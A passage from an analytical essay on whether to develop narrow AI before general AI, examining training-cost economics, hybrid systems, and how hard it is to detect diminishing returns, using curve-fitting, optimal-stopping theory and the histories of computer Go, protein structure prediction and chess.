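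However, these figures leave out the cost of training, where general AI has its largest funding advantage because a company can spread that cost over many uses. Suppose a general model costs $1 billion to train and a narrow one costs $20 million. The narrow model is fifty times cheaper for one task, but a hundred narrow models for a hundred tasks would cost $2 billion, twice as much as the general one. Investors may therefore prefer general AI even if a narrow system would do better on each task for the same money. The fields where narrow AI has fallen behind may be those where nobody had a reason to pay for it.

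### A comparison at equal cost

*AGI soon but narrow works better* favors its thousand narrow networks because an AGI with the same resources would take longer to train and check, answer more slowly and use far more computing power per answer. These are reasons to expect an AGI to need more time and computing power, but the essay has no measurements of performance.

Splitting a training budget among a thousand networks also limits how well each can learn. According to the scaling law that DeepMind fitted for Chinchilla, a model trained with a thousandth of Chinchilla's computing power would be much worse at predicting ordinary text, with a loss of about 2.39 instead of 1.94. A narrow network could make up for this only if its task required much less knowledge, which is plausible for Go and less so for medicine.

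A fairer test would hold the developers and the budget constant and vary only the training material. In mathematics, one laboratory could train three models:

- a mixed model, which spends half its training budget on mathematics and half on everything else
- a full mathematics model, which spends the same total budget on mathematics alone
- a half-budget mathematics model, which sees only the mathematics that the mixed model saw

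All three models would attempt the same unsolved or unpublished problems, with the same budget for each problem. If the mixed model beat the full mathematics model, broad training would be more useful than further training in mathematics. If the full mathematics model won, today's general models would probably owe their lead over narrow ones to money. If the mixed model did no better than the half-budget one, its training outside mathematics didn't help, at least for this purpose.

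The answer could change with the size of the budget. A mathematics model will eventually run out of new mathematical text to train on, and it learns less from repeated text. A mixed model has much more text available. But a mathematics model can also generate problems and check its own proofs in Lean, which may delay the shortage. The laboratory would have to repeat the test at several budgets to see whether the gap between the models widened or narrowed. No developer seems to have published such a comparison at anything near the scale of the 2026 models.

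It would also need repeating in other fields. Feedback comes quickly in mathematics and slowly in biology, so if broad knowledge substitutes for feedback, it should matter more in biology. So far general models have made their greatest advances in mathematics, which counts slightly against that idea, though developers have put much more effort into mathematics.

### Hybrid systems

Many current systems are neither purely general nor purely narrow. In 2025 OpenAI trained its o3 and o4-mini models to decide when to use tools, such as web search, code they write themselves or software that a customer supplies. A general model can use a specialised AI system in the same way. For example, 金融界's *OpenAI称GPT-6无需专用生物模型可设计蛋白质结构，但筛选仍依赖专用模型* (2026) reports that the screening of OpenAI's protein designs relied on two specialised models, Boltz-2 and ESMFold2.

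It is hard to tell how much each part of a hybrid system contributes to its success. Suppose a general model produces 10,000 designs, of which 1% would bind. If a screening model keeps 80% of the binders and 8% of the rest, it leaves 80 binders among 872 designs. The laboratory then sees a success rate of about 9% instead of 1% because of the screening. Researchers could separate the two contributions by testing a random sample of unscreened designs, or by using the same screening model on designs from RFdiffusion and GPT-6.2 for the same targets.

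A general model can also take over a job that once needed a specialised system. In January 2026, mathematicians used GPT-5.2 to find a proof for one of Erdős's problems and Harmonic's Aristotle to translate it into Lean. For the Navier–Stokes proof in September, GPT-6 Astra did the translation itself in 17 hours, according to an OpenAI account quoted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026). Lean, a very narrow system, still checked the result. People trust Lean because it follows fixed rules, so a general model is unlikely to replace it.

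General models also help narrow ones. To give AlphaProof enough practice, DeepMind used a version of Gemini to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. AlphaProof is narrow by any reasonable definition, and the narrow-first plan would allow it. But if the plan had ruled out models like Gemini, DeepMind would have needed another way to get those problems.

If narrow systems improve partly because general models write their code and prepare their data, a ban on better general models would slow that improvement. Gains in narrow AI might then shrink even though it was nowhere near its limits, so people could learn less from the plan about where those limits are.

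## Whether diminishing returns can be recognised in time

Under the narrow-first plan, people consider general AI once the returns from narrow AI diminish, so someone has to decide which returns to measure and judge whether a slowdown is permanent or temporary.

### Which returns to measure

A developer can track a system's score on a test, the usefulness of its output, or how much each additional unit of money or computing power adds. These measures often give conflicting results.

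*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compares performance with computing power in five fields. In chess, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of about 242 rating points. A program that goes from 1 unit of computing power to 10 therefore gains about 27 points per extra unit, but one that goes from 10 units to 100 gains only about 2.7. By this measure, returns in chess had been diminishing since 1957, when the data begin. Yet over the same period chess programs went from novice level to far above the world champion, so anyone who had planned to stop when an extra unit began to add less would have stopped before this improvement.

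Measuring progress against spending gives a different answer. If the price of computing halves every two years, a fixed budget buys ten times as much computing after about six and a half years, so a team that spends the same amount every year makes steady gains. Thompson and colleagues warn that progress will become much more expensive if hardware stops improving at its old pace. Gains would then level off too, but because of the chip industry rather than any limit on chess programs.

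Usefulness can change suddenly while a score rises gradually. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, describe a protein whose structure their laboratory had failed to work out for almost ten years. They had the experimental data but needed a good predicted model to interpret it. On the usual scale from 0 to 100, the best models from other teams scored about 55 and were still too inaccurate to use, so a rise from 30 to 55 would not have helped them. AlphaFold 2's model scored about 80, and with it they solved the structure easily.

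A flat score can also hide progress if the task is getting harder. At the oil company BP, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a 43-percentage-point rise in the success rate of exploratory offshore wells. With fixed computing power, the rate fell by 14 points a year as the easy sites ran out. On these figures, BP had to roughly double its computing power every year to keep its success rate level. Someone who saw only that rate would have thought the software had stopped improving.

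CASP, the protein-prediction contest, has a similar problem because every round uses new proteins. *Evaluation of template‐based modeling in CASP13* points out that assessors may start to treat a larger piece of a protein as a single task once some team can predict how its parts fit together, so the tasks may get harder as the teams get better. The tasks can also get easier. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* used ColabFold, a public tool that had changed little between rounds, to check how hard the proteins were. From 2022 to 2024, the best team's average on a strict version of the main score rose from 71.6 to 77.4, but ColabFold's rose more, from 64.7 to 72.2. The new proteins were therefore probably easier, and the teams had made no obvious progress.

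Tests can also saturate, which means that scores get too close to the maximum to show further improvement. A system that goes from 98% to 99% gains only one point, but it halves its errors. In chess, the strongest engines draw nearly all their games with each other from the normal starting position. An engine that won two games in a hundred against its rival and drew the rest would be rated only about 7 points higher. Thompson and colleagues give the engine Stockfish a rating of 3547 in July 2021, and its 2023 rating, mentioned earlier, was 3545. The two figures may come from different lists. But even if they came from the same list, we could not tell from them whether the engine had stopped improving or the games could no longer measure its improvement.

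A harder test can help show whether progress has really stalled. Chess testers start games from unbalanced positions, which produce fewer draws. CASP's organisers added a stricter score in 2006 to catch what *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction—Round VII* calls "small but significant improvements". If progress reappears on the harder test, the old test had saturated, and if it doesn't, the system may have levelled off.

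### Why early data do not reveal the limit

Suppose that the measure is a good one. People might still hope to fit a curve to the results so far and read off the limit. A common choice is the logistic curve, which grows almost exponentially at first and then levels off. Take

y = e^(0.5t) / (1 + e^(0.5t)/K),

where y is performance, t is time in years and K is the limit. The table compares a field whose limit is 100 with one whose limit is 1,000.

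| Year | Performance if K = 100 | Performance if K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| 6 | 16.7 | 19.7 |
| 9.2 | 50 | 90 |

If measurements are typically off by 10%, the difference in year 4 is too small to notice, even though one limit is ten times the other. By year 6, someone who measured every year and knew the exact growth rate could barely tell the curves apart. But nobody knows the growth rate exactly. A K = 1,000 curve with a growth rate of 0.47 instead of 0.5 stays within 6% of the K = 100 curve until year 6. By year 9.2 it has reached 70, while the K = 100 curve has reached 50.

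*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) shows that early data from S-shaped curves generally reveal a lot about the growth rate but very little about whatever will eventually slow the growth. Some S-shaped curves are exactly exponential until they are halfway to their limit, so even perfect measurements of the first half would not reveal where the limit is.

The errors also tend to go in one direction, with growth predicted to level off too early and too low. Fitted curves usually place the bend close to the present and the limit at about twice the present level. Sandberg and colleagues give the example of "peak oil". Since the 1950s, forecasters have repeatedly predicted that world oil production was about to fall, but it has kept rising. *Forecasting* (2020) describes the same bias. Whatever the software, the fitted curve flattens as early and as low as the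 procedure allows, and noisier data make this worse. *Forecasting* recommends choosing the fit with the highest ceiling, and Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating an early estimate as a lower bound. Without such a correction, a government that used fitted curves to run the narrow-first plan would tend to declare narrow AI exhausted too soon.

Knowing more about a process makes its limit easier to estimate. In 500 runs of a simulation with a true limit of 1, Sandberg and colleagues estimated the limit from five noisy points before the curve's midpoint. The estimates averaged 0.88, or 1.04 when they supplied the correct growth rate. Both averages overstate the method's accuracy, because it assumed from the start that the limit lay between 0 and 2, a range that happens to be centred on the true value. For most uses of AI, nobody can set such a range.

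The essay *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* argues that all exponential growth eventually runs into limits, and that AI will do so at around the level of human knowledge. A reader commenting on the essay agreed that progress would follow an S-shaped curve but expected it to level off far above human level. A record of fast growth is consistent with both predictions.

Diminishing returns are easier to recognise after the midpoint. On the K = 100 curve, the yearly gain peaks at about 12 in year 9 and falls to half that by about year 13, when performance has passed 85% of the limit. Stopping when the yearly gain has halved would therefore give up little further improvement, as long as progress follows a single curve.

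### Three fields that seemed to stall

One method's gains often shrink, and then a different method brings further gains. To see how much this matters, we can apply a simple stopping rule to the history of Go, protein structure prediction and chess. The rule is to stop after three years without a clear gain in the best result.

Go programs have stalled twice. Amateur ranks in Go run from 30 kyu for beginners up to 1 kyu, and then from 1 dan to 7 dan. Each rank is worth about one handicap stone, an extra stone that the weaker player places on the board before the game. The data in computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* put Handtalk, the leading program of 1997, at about 6 kyu. According to *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go*, the best programs were still ranked 6 kyu on a popular Go server just before 2006. Processors got much faster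 in those years, but Go programs could not make good use of the extra speed.

These ranks are rough, partly because Handtalk's strength depended on its opponent. In 1998, a 5 kyu amateur who had studied its weaknesses over many games gave it 20 handicap stones and won, according to computer-go.info.

In 2006 programmers introduced Monte Carlo tree search. A Go program that uses it plays many partly random games from the current position to the end, and concentrates on the moves that win most often. By 2012 the program Zen had reached 4 dan, nine ranks above the best programs of 2006. Programs also beat professionals of the highest rank with smaller handicaps. One won with a seven-stone handicap in 2009, and Zen won with four stones in March 2012.

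Then progress stalled again. In March 2015 the best Go programs still needed a four-stone handicap against professionals. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), programs improved little beyond 4 or 5 dan "despite much effort by researchers", and some of them suspected that the full-sized board had too many possible moves for the method. In October 2015 AlphaGo, which added deep neural networks to the search, beat a professional without a handicap.

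A slowdown can mislead planners, and it can also lead forecasters to replace a good forecast with a worse one. *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016) reports that in 2011 the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in computer Go and predicted superhuman play within four years, which was only one year off. Brundage adds that Yamashita would probably have changed this forecast if he had repeated the exercise in early 2015, because the trend had slowed by then.

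In protein structure, the pause was much longer. Predictions for the hardest proteins were essentially random in the first CASP round, in 1994. They improved somewhat over the next four rounds, although most of the gains were on proteins of intermediate difficulty. Lupas and colleagues describe progress as largely at a standstill between the fifth round, in 2002, and the twelfth, in 2016. The three-year rule would have been triggered at the seventh round, in 2006, when the organisers also introduced their stricter score. Scores on the hardest proteins rose sharply in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 followed two years later.

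Chess had seemed to progress the most steadily of the three. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), Grace found that the best programs' ratings rose about 50 points a year from 1985 to 2007. Ratings jumped in 2008, with "no progress since". AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* puts the jump at four years of normal progress.

Part of this pattern came from how people measured it. The Swedish list that Grace used moved to faster computers in 2008, just as a strong new engine took the lead. On another list, the ratings of all the top engines fell by about 200 points at the start of 2012, presumably because its organisers changed their method. The pause did not last. The best engines were rated roughly 3200 to 3250 in 2013 and about 3550 in 2021. Around 100 points of that gain came in 2020, when Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to judge positions.

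| Field | Last clear gain | Rule fires | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go, before Monte Carlo search | 1997 | About 2000 | A gain of nine ranks between 2006 and 2012 |
| Go, with Monte Carlo search | March 2012 | March 2015 | AlphaGo beat a professional without a handicap in October 2015 |
| Protein structure | 2002 | 2006 | Large gains in 2018 and 2020 |
| Chess | 2008 | 2011 | About 300 more rating points by 2021 |

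The stopping rule applied four times and was wrong each time. But chess, Go and protein structure are famous partly because progress resumed, so they are not a fair sample. In draughts, by contrast, a program that cannot lose leaves no room for a better result, so stopping there would remain the right decision.

Predicting the structure of single proteins may now be another such case. AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4, and Lupas and colleagues consider models that score above 95 to be as accurate as those built from laboratory data. If the gains have ended, it is because this task leaves little room for improvement. Biologists also want to know how a protein changes shape and what it binds to, and better systems for those tasks would extend what narrow AI can do even if the original score never rose again.

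Go is a less clear case. *CGOS max rating graph* (Yamashita, 2020) plots the best ratings on a server where Go programs play each other. Deep learning raised the best ratings sharply on the full-sized board in 2016 but only a little on the 9×9 board, perhaps because programs were already closer to perfect play there. Yet in November 2012 three professionals had won all six of their 9×9 games against the program Zen, so programs then still had some room to improve.

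### The "wall" of 2024

Something similar happened with general models in November 2024, when news reports claimed that OpenAI's next large model was improving less than the company had hoped. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, had levelled off. Many commentators concluded that AI progress had stalled.

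Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) repeated the claim in July. It acknowledged that companies now hoped for gains from letting models reason longer before answering, but argued that these gains had been smaller than the earlier ones and limited to fields with clear answers, such as mathematics and coding. It also said there was no sign that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary technician.

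Within two weeks, general models from OpenAI and Google had earned gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sixteen months later, a mathematician working with Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis. On Epoch AI's index, progress since September 2024 has been more than twice as fast as progress among models without the new kind of reasoning.

The people who said AI had hit a wall were partly right about scaling up the first stage of training, but they mistook a slowdown in that method for a slowdown in AI. OpenAI made GPT-4.5 mainly this way. On Anthropic's own index, which is separate from Epoch's, GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o but trailed o1, a reasoning model that was no better than GPT-4o at predicting text. So the old method still brought gains, but a newer one brought more. Brookings was also right that progress was fastest where answers are easy to check, and many of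 the most striking results since then have been in mathematics.

This mistake was easier to avoid than the one about Go in 2015. OpenAI had released its first reasoning models two months before the news reports, so the replacement was already public. The three-year rule would not have applied either, because the best models had never gone that long without improving.

### Stopping too early and never stopping

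In the narrow-first plan, stopping means ending the narrow phase and deciding whether to build general AI. People who stop too early may accept the risks of general AI to get benefits that narrow AI was about to deliver. A government that had applied the three-year rule to protein structure would have declared narrow methods exhausted in 2006, fourteen years before AlphaFold 2.

The opposite error is to wait forever. Nobody can examine methods that do not exist yet, so however long narrow AI goes without progress, someone who opposes general AI can say that a better narrow method may be coming. If narrow AI has levelled off, waiting deprives people of whatever only general AI could provide, including treatments for people who will die in the meantime.

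The earlier example of the plan's value can show how reliable the decision has to be. In that example, building general AI was worth 70 units, and narrow AI was equally likely to turn out to be worth 90 or 40. Developing narrow AI first was worth 80 on average, if people always recognised which case they were in. Now let a be the probability that people wrongly give up on narrow AI when it would be worth 90, and b the probability that they keep waiting when it is stuck at 40. The average value of the plan becomes

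80 − 10a − 15b.

If both errors are equally likely, the plan beats building general AI immediately only when each has a probability below 40%. People who decided by tossing a coin would get 67.5, less than the 70 from not waiting. If moving to general AI late also loses 10 units, the probability of each error has to be below 20%.

These values are invented, but they show that the plan can work even with a fairly unreliable test, as long as delay does little harm. We cannot estimate the real value of a from the four false alarms above, because the fields are not a fair sample. To estimate b, we would need a list of narrow fields that had really levelled off, which is hard to compile because progress could resume in any of them.

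### What optimal-stopping theory needs to know

Mathematicians have studied the question of when to stop searching, under the name of optimal-stopping theory. The basic idea is to continue as long as one more try is worth more than it costs. If z is the best result so far, X is the uncertain result of the next try and c is its cost, this means continuing while

E[max(X − z, 0)] > c,

where E is the average over the possible results. Working out that average requires the probability of each possible size of gain, including the rare large ones.

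In the best-known puzzle in optimal stopping theory, an employer interviews candidates in random order and has to accept or reject each one on the spot. The best strategy is to reject roughly the first 37% and then hire the next candidate who is better than all of them. To use this strategy, the employer has to know how many candidates will come. In protein structure prediction, nobody knows how many methods remain to be found or how good the best of them is.

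A record of past failures does little to fill this gap. Suppose another year of work on a narrow system costs 1 unit and a breakthrough would be worth 40. If the chance of a breakthrough is 5% a year, another year's work is worth 2 units on average, so the work should continue. If the chance is 1%, the year is worth only 0.4 units, so the work should stop. Ten years without a breakthrough would be unsurprising in either case, since the probability is 60% in the first and 90% in the second. Someone who initially thought the two cases equally likely would still give the first a 40% probability after those ten years. Another year would then be worth about 1.04 units, barely enough to justify continuing.

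The size of the breakthrough is as uncertain as its probability. If it might be worth 400 units instead of 40, even a 1% chance justifies another year. The history of a field gives little guidance, because most fields have had only two or three major changes of method. Before 2006, Go programmers had no example in their own field of a change that would bring nine ranks in six years.

The standard theory also assumes that stopping means keeping the best result so far. In the narrow-first plan, stopping may lead to a general system that people cannot take back, which is a reason to demand stronger evidence before stopping. But people who die during a long wait cannot benefit from a later change of mind.

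### Ways to reduce the errors

People can look at several measures at once. While overall scores at CASP stood still, researchers were improving at one part of making a good prediction. From about 2010, they got better at using related proteins to infer which parts of a chain touch each other, and in 2017 deep learning improved these inferences further. Anyone who tracked only the overall score would have missed this. In Go, too, Brundage notes that Facebook's program had gained two or three ranks in a few months with the help of neural networks, shortly before DeepMind announced AlphaGo's first victory.

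Comparing programs on the same hardware also shows whether the methods are improving, apart from any gains from faster machines. Thompson and colleagues mention a study in which a modern chess program, run on an ordinary personal computer from 1994, would have matched Kasparov.

But the more measures people follow, the more likely it is that at least one will seem to improve by chance. If each of five independent measures has a 20% chance of showing a false gain in a given period, at least one will do so 67% of the time. People who waited for all five to stall would therefore usually continue even after real progress had ended. They could instead require most of the measures to stall, or give more weight to those that predict later progress.

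Agreeing on thresholds in advance would make it harder to change the standard once the results are in. The agreement would also have to fix the test and the scoring method, because a change like the one that lowered chess ratings by 200 points could trigger a stop or prevent one.

A test for diminishing returns should also specify how much effort developers must make before a stall counts. Individuals, pairs or university teams wrote most Go programs before AlphaGo, whereas DeepMind used 15 to 20 people and far more computing power. Brundage points out that hardware alone raised the rating of AlphaGo versions from about 2200 to well over 3000, or from amateur to professional strength. The pause before AlphaGo may therefore have come partly from small budgets. Without a condition on effort, a company that wanted permission to build general AI could cause a stall in narrow AI by neglecting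 it.

Waiting periods reduce false alarms but delay the recognition of real plateaus. In protein structure prediction, sixteen years passed without a clear gain. A rule that avoided all four false alarms would have had to wait longer than that, which would be very expensive in fields that really had levelled off. It would be better to shorten the wait and use it to give several independent teams large budgets to try new methods. If they all failed, that would be stronger evidence of a plateau than the same number of years without such an effort. It still wouldn't be proof, as the Go prize that expired unclaimed in 2000 shows.

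Finally, the people who decide whether narrow AI has levelled off should not gain from the answer. Companies that sell general AI would profit from an early end to the narrow phase, while makers of narrow systems would profit from a late one. CASP is a good model. Its founders wanted a fair test because some earlier successes seemed to involve proteins whose structures the predictors already knew, so it uses only unpublished structures. The organisers also hide the teams' names from the assessors, who in 2020 knew AlphaFold 2 only as group 427. One assessor remarked that the group had either nearly solved the problem or cheated, so Lupas and colleagues offered a protein whose structure they had not been able to solve as a check.

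Such judges can establish what has happened so far. During CASP's long pause, honest assessors with good measures would have reported, correctly, that progress had nearly stopped. They could not have known that it would resume in 2018. A panel asked in 2010 whether narrow methods were exhausted might well have said yes.
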